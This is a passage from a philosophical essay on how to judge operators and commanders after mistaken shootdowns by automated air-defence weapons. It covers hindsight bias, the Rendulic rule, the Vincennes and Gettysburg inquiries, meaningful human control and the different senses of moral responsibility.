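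Participants who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and that the farmer had less reason to rule it out. They also agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of the risk, and they blamed her more. Judgments about what she had reason to believe and about her negligence accounted for nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame, but not for most of its effect on how much punishment people thought she deserved. So correcting an investigator's view of what was foreseeable may remove much of the excess blame, but people may still want a harsher penalty when somebody has died.

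Kneer and Skoczeń then tested three ways to reduce the bias. They asked some participants to estimate the probability of harm before learning the outcome, asked others to imagine different outcomes, and gave others an expert's statement of how likely the harm had been beforehand. The first two methods reduced the bias somewhat, and the expert's statement worked best.

After a shootdown, an expert could tell the inquiry how often a silent track turns out to be a missile. The figure has to reflect the base rate of missiles at the time of the shot. It is meant to keep the outcome from influencing the inquiry's judgment, so the expert should calculate it from data collected before the shot.

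### What the outcome can legitimately show

An investigator shouldn't always ignore the outcome. Wittlin points out in *Hindsight Evidence* that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions. Such evidence is most useful when nobody knows what the person did.

Suppose operators skip the IFF query for one missile label in ten. The others send it, hold fire if the reply is friendly and consent if there is no reply. As before, 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply. If the label is false, an operator who skips the query always shoots down the jet, and one who sends it does so only 2% of the time. The chance that an operator who shot down a friendly jet had skipped the query is therefore:

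0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 85%

Before learning the outcome, an investigator should have put the chance that the operator failed to check at 10%. It is rational to become more suspicious after learning that the pilot died. But if the system's log shows that the operator sent the query and got no reply, the suspicion should disappear, and the death provides no further evidence about whether the operator checked.

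### The Rendulic rule

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through northern Norway. Expecting Soviet forces to pursue him, he had his troops force out the inhabitants and destroy their houses. The pursuit didn't come. In the Hostages Trial, which ended in 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of the devastation. Talbert and Wolfendale's *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* quotes the judgment, which found that conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time" were enough for him to "honestly conclude" that the destruction was urgently necessary.

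Under what lawyers now call the Rendulic rule, a military decision should be judged on the information available when it was made. Military manuals contain versions of it. Under the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, commanders are to assess in good faith the information available to them at the time. The British manual refers to information from all sources that is reasonably available to commanders, which leaves more room to ask whether they should have found out more.

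Under the rule, an investigator may not use the outcome to judge the commander's decision. The rule doesn't specify how good the commander's reasons had to be, or how hard the commander had to look for information before deciding.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A mistake is honest if the person sincerely believed what turned out to be false. It is reasonable if a competent person in the same position could have believed it after making the checks one could fairly expect. The operator who consents after 18 seconds without sending the query honestly believes she is stopping a missile. But since she had time to check, her belief isn't reasonable.

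Legal scholars disagree about whether an honest mistake must also be reasonable to excuse a commander. In Talbert and Wolfendale's summary, Yasmin Naqvi reads the Rendulic rule as requiring both honesty and reasonableness, while Marko Milanovic thinks the law of war requires only honesty. Adil Haque argues that under the Rome Statute even an unreasonable mistake leads to acquittal, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. A commander who never considered whether civilians were present would lack both. Haque considers this a serious defect and proposes a new crime of negligent killing.

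An honest belief can't be enough to excuse someone from moral blame. If it were, people could avoid blame by not checking whether they were right. Montgomery already requires more than honesty in his defence of the Vincennes captain, since he appeals to what the captain could reasonably have known.

It is difficult to account for what someone could have found out but didn't. Baron and Hershey divide information into what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If an operator never sent an IFF query that would have brought a friendly reply, only the judge knows about that reply. It would still be wrong to ignore it, because the operator could have had it ten seconds after asking.

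| Information in the 40-second case | Does it count against an operator who consents without checking? |
|---|---|
| The track's label, speed and course on her screen | Yes, if they gave her a reason to doubt the label |
| The friendly reply that an IFF query would have brought | Yes, because she had time to get it |
| A neighbouring unit's knowledge that the jet was friendly | No, because the voice check takes three seconds too long |
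| The identity of the wreckage | No |

Hindsight bias can still affect the second row. After a shootdown, the check that would have saved the pilot stands out from all the others the operator might have made. An investigator should therefore ask whether a trained operator would have picked out that check beforehand. A trained operator would easily have picked out the IFF query, but an officer on the Vincennes would have needed unusual foresight to ask whether the airliner's track number had changed.

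Knowing the outcome can affect even an "objective" test of reasonableness, because people often judge what is reasonable by imagining what others would have done. Aiyer and colleagues found that participants' views about whether most people would have chosen the operation also depended on how it turned out.

### The objection that honest mistakes excuse too much

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A Pentagon investigation called it an "honest mistake". Talbert and Wolfendale object that this phrase makes such deaths sound like bad luck for which nobody is to blame.

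Talbert and Wolfendale rely on the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine and systemic accidents. A genuine accident is one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Systemic accidents keep happening because of how an organisation works, for example because of its rules of engagement or choice of weapons. Crawford notes that civilian deaths rose and fell as the United States changed its rules, so they can't all have been unavoidable. Yet each person involved in a strike has only some of the information and may truthfully say they didn't know civilians were there. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that an inquiry limited to those individuals will find no one responsible.

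They tie blame to attitudes, so they think making too little effort to check is blameworthy when it shows a lack of concern for the victims. To judge how much effort is enough, they suggest asking what the American military would demand if American civilians were at similar risk.

The best reply is that the objection supports a separate judgment of the institution but doesn't change the judgment of the individual. Talbert and Wolfendale themselves accept that a commander's belief can be honest and reasonable, and that it may be unfair to expect a different belief in the time available. A Patriot crew in 2003 might have made an honest and reasonable mistake about a track even though the Army could have predicted that its training and choice of mode would lead to such mistakes. Calling the error an "honest mistake" would then be fair to the crew but misleading about the Army's role.

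The amount of time also matters. Unlike a team with hours to plan a strike, an operator with 20 seconds can't show concern by looking again, so her failure to check is no evidence of how much she cares. If she has 40 seconds, not checking is some evidence, and Talbert and Wolfendale's objection applies to her in full.

Predictable accidents may not always reveal disregard for the victims. The Gettysburg's crew endangered American aviators, whose lives the Navy had good reason to value. An institution can care about people and still kill them by letting equipment and training decay. It is still to blame, but the fault may be incompetence more than disregard.

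### The verdicts on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg

The Navy's two best-known inquiries into mistaken Aegis engagements reached opposite conclusions about the captains.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 290 people on an airliner died | One US jet lost, another narrowly missed; nobody died |
| Verdict on the captain's decision | Prudent | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |
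| Information the investigators judged it by | What he used, much of it false reports from his crew | The "totality of information available" to him |
| Immediate situation | Fighting gunboats | Earlier missile attacks that night; recovering aircraft |

The verdicts on the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg may differ partly because investigators judged them by different standards. The Vincennes's computer had the airliner's true altitude, so its captain's decision would have looked much worse if investigators had considered all the information in the ship's systems. The Gettysburg's captain might have looked better if investigators had considered only what his team told him.

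"Totality of information available" is ambiguous. If it covers everything anyone aboard knew, no captain could meet the standard, because nobody can question a whole crew in a minute. If it covers only what reached the captain, he benefits from running a ship where the crew doesn't tell him what they know. A fairer reading is that knowledge held elsewhere on the ship counts against the person who fired if they had a reason to ask for it and could have got the answer in time.

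The Gettysburg's captain had reason to ask, because he knew that commanders had reassigned some of the returning jets. An operator who had just come on watch and believed that everyone had landed had much less reason to. If, as Kevin Eyer claims, a correct identification of the jet got stuck in the computer, it would be unfair to hold that identification against anyone who didn't know to look for it.

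On the same reading, the airliner's true altitude is grounds for blaming the Vincennes's air-threat adviser, who had it in front of him, but hardly for blaming the captain, who had no obvious reason to ask again.

A captain who couldn't get the information in time can still be blamed if he should have arranged weeks earlier for it to reach him. This is a tracing argument, which traces blame back to an earlier failure. An inquiry should report that failure as a separate finding, so that the final decision doesn't look more careless than it was.

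Judging the crew on the "totality" of the facts is also risky, because investigators read the relevant facts in order, with most of the irrelevant ones removed. The crew received the same facts in pieces, among radio calls, other tracks and a helicopter landing. A report can make it seem obvious that the jet was friendly when this may not have been obvious in the control room.

### Why two cases can't show bias

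The captain whose ship killed 290 people got the milder verdict, but both verdicts could be right. The Vincennes's captain was in a gun battle, whereas the Gettysburg's captain had a carrier's own aircraft returning around him. The inquiries also took place more than 36 years apart, with different investigators, standards and evidence. The difference in verdicts therefore doesn't show that the Navy resists outcome bias, or that it judges captains more harshly when they fire on Americans.

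A mild verdict does not show that the outcome had no influence, either. The Vincennes inquiry might have been milder still if the missiles had missed. To measure the bias, we would need to know what verdict the same investigators would have reached on the same facts with a different outcome. Broude and Levy could create that comparison because they invented the outcomes, but a real incident has only one.

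The Gettysburg shootdown offers a partial comparison, because one of the ship's two missiles hit a jet and the other narrowly missed. Whether a missile hits is not evidence of how sound the decision to launch it was, so the second shot deserves no extra leniency. The investigators criticised the strike group's admiral for failing to stop that shot even though it hurt nobody, which is a small sign that they were judging decisions and not just results.

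### Rebuilding what was on the display

An inquiry can reduce these biases by reconstructing the decision before anyone judges it. A technical team with no say in the verdict should collect the recordings and build a timeline that stops at the moment of decision. For each second, the team should list separately what the system had recorded, what each screen was set to show, and what each person heard or did. On the Vincennes, the system recorded a climb, the captain's screen showed gunboats, and people on the voice circuit reported a descent. A timeline that listed only the climb would badly mislead anyone judging the captain, even though it was accurate.

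The clocks used to reconstruct the event have to agree, because an error of even ten seconds could make it seem that an operator ignored a reply that hadn't arrived. Published chronologies of the Gettysburg shootdown differ by about a minute, which is longer than the whole window in the 40-second case.

The team can then replay the screens and voice circuits at full speed to trained operators who don't know the case. It should pause at set points to ask what they think the track is, how sure they are and what they would do next. It should also run the replay without pauses, because pauses give them time to think that the original crew didn't have. If 14 out of 20 operators fire, it is hard to call the original decision unreasonable, though those who fired may share a gap in their training. If 18 send the IFF query first, the original operator who skipped it needs to explain why.

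Anyone who watches such a replay will suspect that it ended in disaster, because inquiries are held after failures. The team should therefore mix it with replays in which the label was right and firing saved the ship. Those judging the operator should watch the same mix and write down their view of each decision before they learn any of the outcomes. This may be impossible for a famous shootdown, in which case the best remaining safeguard is an expert's statement of the probabilities.

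Recordings may show what was on the operator's screen but not whether she looked at it. Her memory may not help much either, since she usually learns what she hit within minutes and, like some of the Vincennes's crew, may sincerely remember something that the tapes contradict. Investigators should take her account before showing her the timeline, and consider whether a mismatch could be a memory error before they treat it as a lie.

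Once the assessors have recorded their views, they can learn the result and use it as evidence about what remains unknown. For example, if the operator's log is lost, the result may help show whether she sent the query. An assessor who then wants to change a verdict should have to name the fact that changed it. The pilot's death doesn't count, because the operator couldn't have known about it when she decided.

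## Meaningful human control applied to the engagement operator

An inquiry can clear the operator without establishing whether anyone controlled the weapon. Diplomats and campaigners discuss this problem as one of "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 stated the basic principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide agreement, but nobody had explained in detail what it required engineers or commanders to do.

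Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give an account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. (Van den Hoven also argued that an operator who can't inspect a system can't justify departing from it.) They first reject two weaker ideas of control. Being present isn't enough, because a person may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Deliberately contributing to the outcome isn't enough either if the person can't respond properly in the circumstances or doesn't know what the machine can really do.

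### From one person's mechanism to a whole system

Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control concerns the mechanism inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to the equipment through which people act. In the 40-second case, the mechanism therefore includes the operator, the radar, the labelling software and the display. Each half of guidance control becomes a condition that this larger system must meet.

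The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, under which the whole system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. This means that if the facts or reasons had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work until someone noticed that most of the wolves stood in snow and that the software was detecting the snow. Labelling software could make a similar mistake by treating anything fast and approaching as a missile, and tests that included no fast friendly jets would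 not reveal it.

The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold its effects against them, given their role.

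The tracing condition differs from a tracing argument, which connects a person's ignorance to that same person's earlier choice. Someone who has never used the console can satisfy the condition.

One person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, and between them they have all the necessary knowledge, but there is still a responsibility gap.

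### Both conditions in the 40-second case

In the invented case, the relevant reasons are to stop missiles and to spare friendly aircraft. Suppose the software labels 100 friendly jets as missiles. By the earlier figure, two of them would fail to answer an IFF query, so a crew that always sends the query and acts on the reply spares 98. A crew with a 20-second window has no time to send the query, and if it goes by the label, it spares none. The software is the same in both cases, so whether the system tracks the relevant reasons depends partly on how much time the crew has.

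A crew that held fire at every label would spare all 100 jets but let every missile through. That isn't tracking, because the crew would respond the same way whether the target was a jet or a missile.

Planners can also improve tracking without changing the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. In air defence, planners could similarly route returning jets away from the area where the weapon may fire.

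Now suppose a commander has put the weapon in veto mode with a 20-second window. The commander has read the test reports, knows how often missile labels are false, and has good reason to think that firing on them still saves lives. The commander also accepts that any mistake will be the commander's to answer for. This satisfies the tracing condition, and the tracking condition too if that level of reliability is good enough for the purpose. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the threshold open.)

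The operator did nothing to meet either condition. She came on watch an hour ago, believes the labels are nearly always right, and has no time to check any of them. If the weapon kills a friendly pilot, it will have been under meaningful human control, but blaming her would still be unfair.

An operator can also be to blame when the tracing condition fails. Suppose nobody properly understands a weapon, and its operator sees a friendly IFF reply with 12 seconds left but consents to the engagement because she is bored. The tracing condition fails, but she is still to blame, since she didn't need to understand the software to see that the reply was friendly. So the theory can help establish whether somebody is answerable for what a weapon does, but it can't settle whether that person is the operator.

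Researchers on automated driving have found the same problem. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, stress that the two conditions concern the capacities of the system as a whole. They also warn that manufacturers and the law may assign drivers a responsibility that is unreasonable in practice, because drivers need between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from the automation. If an operator varied that much in how long she took to read the alert, then reading, querying and deciding could take 20 seconds, which is half the 40-second window, or 44 seconds, which exceeds it.

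### Whether a commander can satisfy the tracing condition

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people don't have to exercise control right before the attack, but doubt that following the procedures is enough.

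Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can operate lawfully in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. A regulation can require a commander to assess all of this, but that doesn't make the commander able to do it. Holding the commander responsible instead of the operator may therefore only shift the blame to a more senior person who didn't understand the weapon.

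### Four properties for designers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. Its examples are cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly easily to a weapon crew.

| Property | What it might mean in the 40-second case |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits on where and how it may operate, and keeps to them | The weapon can't fire into the corridor that returning jets use |
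| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The operator knows that the label ignores IFF; the alert allows for the time she needs to read it |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority | She has time for the query, and her orders let her refuse |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility | Records show who chose the mode, and that person knew what the choice involved |

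The third property bears most directly on blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An operator with 20 seconds may have full authority to refuse, but she lacks the ability to tell a false label from a true one. Making her responsible for telling them apart would break the rule. She can still be responsible for what she can do, such as reading the label correctly.

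The fourth property includes a forward link and a backward link. The forward link requires people to be aware of their moral responsibility when they make a decision. The backward link requires that investigators can trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. An armed force could build the backward link without the forward one by logging every button press. After a shootdown, investigators could then use the log to name an operator very quickly, even one who had no idea what her consent was supposed to guarantee.

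### Scoring the operator

Tests of the tracking condition can be quite simple in principle. *CARE-Drive* (2026), a framework for automated driving, checks whether a model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, without examining its internal workings. Instructors could test a weapon and its crew in a similar way by running the same track twice, once with a friendly reply and once without, to see whether the outcome changes. Another driving project, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), combines measures of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. For weapon crews, it would be useful to know when their behaviour does not match their sense of control.

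In 2019, Calvert and other researchers devised a stepwise assessment of the tracing condition. It rates each person on four aspects, using a six-point scale. For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest rating anyone receives. The running score is the lowest of these top ratings so far, so a low one caps the score at every later step. The table applies this method to the 40-second weapon, using invented ratings from 0 to 5.

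| Aspect | Operator | Commander | Designer | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the system | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Is involved in its use | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Understands the system and can use it | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Understands their own moral responsibility | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The weapon scores 4 out of 5. When the operator is scored alone, her score drops to 1 at the third step, because nobody told her how often the labels are wrong, and it stays there. An investigator who saw only the weapon's score might conclude that the operator was well placed to prevent the death.

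The method also has a more basic flaw. In this table, the designer supplies the understanding and the commander supplies the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this gap, and taking the highest rating at each step hides it. A better version would require one person to do well on both of the last two aspects. The commander is the best candidate here, with 2 as the lower of the two ratings.

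Even the operator's own score of 1 isn't an automatic excuse, since she may have skipped the class that would have raised it.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a single number for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate the deploying state from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and add the ratings up with these weights:

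Control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85%, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues scored 11 past state cyber operations, and none got above 0.66. They say the weights and pass marks are illustrative. The only example that passed under their own scoring, an imaginary defensive system, failed when three instances of a language model rated it independently.

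A weapon with perfect ratings on everything except time, where it got zero, would score 0.90 and clear the lower pass mark. Its crew would have a reliable stop button but no time to press it. Nayak and colleagues recognise that a good total can hide a bad component, so they also require a separate check of each dimension, which this weapon would fail. The bigger limitation for judging a weapon crew is that the framework measures a state's control. It doesn't apply to approval mode, and in veto mode a low score would be a reason to criticise whoever fielded the weapon.

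### The human as an accountability attractor

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who proposed if-then rules for how much human control each use of a weapon requires, give the human three roles. The first is to act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. The second is to be an "accountability attractor", someone who meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon causes a breach of the law. The third is to ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

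"Attractor" is an unfortunate word because it suggests someone who is there to draw blame. An armed force could assign a named human to each weapon, satisfy those who wanted a human in control, and have somebody ready to blame. Elish called this pattern a moral crumple zone. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", meaning someone sane and well-meaning whose part in the decision is so small that they have lost their independence, their grasp of the situation and their power to act. Devitt thinks such soldiers aren't responsible for their decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that people shouldn't be in the system merely as subjects to blame.

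Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer that a scapegoat doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility, and so can't serve as an accountability attractor. That answer is good but limited. It also suggests a practical test. If an operator has no time to act as a fail-safe against a false label, she shouldn't be the accountability attractor for false labels either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include a similar safeguard with the word "legitimately". An operator who knows that the Navy will blame her whatever happens doesn't satisfy the tracing condition just by knowing this, because the blame has to be legitimate. But their two conditions don't explain when it is legitimate to blame a particular person, so we still need the three conditions for fair blame.

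### Control set in advance

Devitt's alternative is to look for control before deployment rather than in the seconds when nobody can exercise it. She proposes that commanders write "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. A directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions it covers, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep.

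To write a directive, commanders would have to rehearse with the system in simulation, with fast engagements slowed down so that they could think through each decision. They would also need expert advice and all the relevant facts. In medicine, misleading information can undermine a patient's directive, and Devitt thinks that a commander who was given only some of the facts likewise can't bear full moral responsibility for the result.

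For the 40-second weapon, a directive might require the system to send the IFF query automatically as soon as it classifies a track as a missile, and to hold fire if the reply is friendly. The directive could also list the operator's remaining duties, such as reporting equipment faults. She would then be answerable for a few duties she is able to perform, and the commander would be answerable for the rest.

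The medical precedent isn't encouraging. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that nobody planned for. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a narrow set of functions and won't change its mind. But the sky may not match the plan, as the Army found with Patriot's automatic default in 2003. A directive should therefore include the conditions under which it lapses, and name the person who has to watch for them. (Devitt doesn't argue that any particular weapon is acceptable, only that one whose use is justified should have a directive.)

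### The November 2026 treaty talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026 their group of government experts agreed on a report containing elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Campaigners wanted the review conference in Geneva that November to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

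The conference ended early on 21 November without a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the instrument might also combine binding and non-binding parts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

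The reported outcome includes no standard of human control, so the conference did not change what a crew must be able to see or do before it fires, and existing law still applies. According to Prompt Media, the UN holds that states and the people involved in decisions to use these weapons remain responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That position rules out blaming the software, but it does not settle which of those people should be held responsible for a particular death.

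A future agreement might not cover every operator who needs it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes the weapons under discussion as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. On that definition, a weapon in approval mode falls outside the talks, even if its operator has 20 seconds and no way to check the label. If the agreement required only a human with a stop button for the weapons it does cover, a state could comply by giving the button to somebody who never has time to press it.

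## What an operator answers for when blame is misplaced

An operator who has a stop button but no time to press it doesn't deserve blame for the pilot's death. It would still be strange if nobody asked her what happened, or if she didn't care. People use "responsible" for several relations between a person and an outcome, and philosophers disagree about how many there are.

### Three senses of responsibility

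The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes two senses of responsibility that Gary Watson distinguished in 1996. An act is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so shows something about what she stands for. Holding her accountable means demanding certain conduct of her and responding adversely if she falls short. Watson thinks accountability raises questions of fairness that judging character doesn't. A man from a squalid background may have cruel values that are his own, yet it may be unfair to hold him to standards he had little chance to learn.

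David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added a third sense of responsibility, answerability. A person is answerable for something if it reflects her judgment about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask her to justify it. Shoemaker ties attributability to character and accountability to regard for other people. He thinks a person can be responsible in one sense but not another.

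The table applies the three senses to an operator. (Watson and Shoemaker weren't writing about weapon crews, so matching the senses to the three conditions for fair blame takes some interpretation.)

| | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the operator | Her act expresses her values | Her act reflects her judgment about reasons | She failed to show others the regard she owed them |
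| What others may do | Judge her character | Ask her to justify the act, and criticise a bad answer | Resent, reproach or penalise her |
| Control | The act came from her values | The act depended on her judgment | Needed in full |
| Knowledge | She knew what she was doing, or her ignorance shows what she cares about | Enough to have had reasons; ignorance may be a good answer | She knew or should have known |
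| Reasonable alternative | Not needed | Not needed; the lack of one may be a good answer | Needed |

To be answerable for an attitude, a person must be able to control it through judgment, but she need not have chosen it. Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, points out that nobody chooses to fear a snake, but the fear should go once you realise the snake is rubber. An operator can likewise be answerable for believing a label, although she can't simply decide what to believe.

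### Angela Smith's case for a single kind

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She thinks that being morally responsible for something means being open to a demand to justify it. We can ask a person to justify her decision to consent, but we can only ask her to explain why she is short, because nobody can justify their height. Whether a person who is responsible for something also deserves criticism for it depends on whether she broke a moral norm.

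Smith objects that attributability covers too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder affects how people treat others, so it helps explain their conduct, but we don't call someone a coward when terror of contamination keeps her at home. If you call Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend, and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder, you take it back. Smith concludes that we judge people's characters this way only when we think they can answer for what they did.

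Smith's objection to accountability starts from two of Shoemaker's examples. Every year George gives his wife Martha carnations for their anniversary, though she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith imagines that Martha loses patience and tells him off about the carnations. George has done nothing new, so Martha's anger can't have given him a different kind of responsibility. The affairs are just a worse failure and justify a harsher response.

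Smith seems right that other people's reactions can't change what someone is responsible for. This matters after a shootdown, when public anger may depend on who was in the aircraft. But penalizing an operator needs more justification than questioning her, because it does more harm. The capacitarian Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, argues that the most basic disagreement in this field is about the role of deserved harm. Smith allows that legal punishment may have to meet further conditions. So an investigator needs a stronger case for reproaching an operator than for questioning her, however many kinds of responsibility there are.

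### Three operators

Suppose a pilot dies in each of three cases. In the first, the operator reads a friendly IFF reply with 12 seconds to spare and consents anyway. In the second, the operator has only a 20-second window, which leaves no time for a query, and she consents on a false label. In the third, an operator in veto mode reads the alert and freezes until the window closes.

| Operator | Attributable to her? | Answerable? | Accountable? |
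|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the friendly reply | Yes | Yes, with no good answer | Yes, unless she has some other excuse |
| Followed a false label with no time to check | Yes, as an attempt to stop a missile | Yes, with a good answer | No, if firing was reasonable given the stakes |
| Froze | Doubtful | Probably not | No, unless the freeze traces back to an earlier fault |

How bad it was for the operator to ignore the reply depends on why she did it. Shoemaker describes a party host whose loud music is keeping a neighbour awake. He might leave it on because he dislikes her, because he gives her sleep too little weight, or because he is having so much fun that he doesn't see her sleep as a reason to turn it down. The operator might want the pilot dead, care more about avoiding a row with her commander than about the pilot's life, or be so absorbed in the countdown that she doesn't see the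 word "friendly" as a reason to stop.

Shoemaker thinks that people hold one another responsible even for failing to see a reason, although such a failure doesn't come from a choice or a judgment. That seems fair to the host, but it is harsher on the operator. Terror can absorb her attention as completely as a party can absorb the host's, and a failure caused by terror is much weaker evidence of how much she cares.

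The operator who had no time to check is the clearest case of someone who must answer for a decision but is not to blame for it. Her superiors can require her to explain why she consented. She can say that the label read "missile", that a query would have taken too long, and that a real missile might have killed 20 people. This is a complete answer, so she deserves neither reproach nor punishment. Smith can agree, since on her view the operator is responsible for the decision and has justified it.

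Demanding an answer can itself become a punishment, for instance if it involves a hostile public hearing and a year's suspension. An operator who expects a penalty also has a reason to say as little as possible. It would be better to take her account separately from any disciplinary case, and to tell her beforehand who will see it.

System logs can't replace the operator's own account of her decision. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system produced an output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. A log may show that the operator consented after 18 seconds, but not why she thought consenting was justified.

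The third operator can say that she froze because she was terrified. That explains the freeze but doesn't justify it, much as a person can explain their height but not justify it. Smith doesn't hold people responsible for genuinely phobic attitudes, and a complete freeze seems similar. But an operator who waited because she doubted the label made a judgment, and she can defend it. Both operators sat still for 40 seconds, so an inquiry should find out why an operator didn't act before saying that she froze.

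The Navy may still reassign the operator who froze, because she might freeze again. Reassigning her isn't a reproach, though it may feel like one. In approval mode, the same freeze would have saved the pilot, but nobody would have praised her judgment for it.

### Agent-regret and the duty to explain

In his essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander doesn't, even one sitting beside him in the cab. Williams called this agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too quickly.

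The operator who followed a false label is in much the same position. She can think her decision was reasonable and still be haunted by having made it. Williams allowed that people can feel agent-regret about actions in which they see themselves as participants, so the feeling also makes sense for whoever labelled the track. An investigator shouldn't treat expressions of agent-regret as confessions, because someone who says "I killed him" may be describing what happened without believing she was careless.

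A commander's regret can differ from an operator's. Filler takes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that even a justified decision to do harm leaves a "moral remainder". Suppose a commander chose veto mode during a missile barrage, knowing that it would probably save many lives and might kill a friendly pilot. The commander accepted a risk to someone else's life, while the operator thought she was stopping a missile. Filler adds that commanders can't avoid this remainder by refusing to use a better system, because people may die as a result of that choice too.

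An operator without fault may also have duties after the event. She may be the only person who knows what the alert looked like to someone in a hurry, and the next crew needs that information. Seumas Miller (2025) distinguishes retrospective responsibility, for what has already happened, from prospective responsibility, for what someone has yet to do. The operator's duty to help prevent a repeat is prospective and doesn't depend on guilt. If she lies about the alert to protect a friend in the design team, she becomes blameworthy for the lie, though still not for the shot. (The duty has limits. If she might face criminal charges, she can fairly ask for a lawyer first.)

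She may also choose to take responsibility, for example by writing to the pilot's family or by campaigning for a better display. This can be admirable and can help the family, but it doesn't change whether she was at fault. Vice Admiral Wikoff's statement about the Gettysburg was different because he was admitting that he had failed to assess a risk. Armed forces should be wary of letting a junior operator take on too much responsibility, since her offer may suit people who have more to answer for.

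### Accepting responsibility in advance

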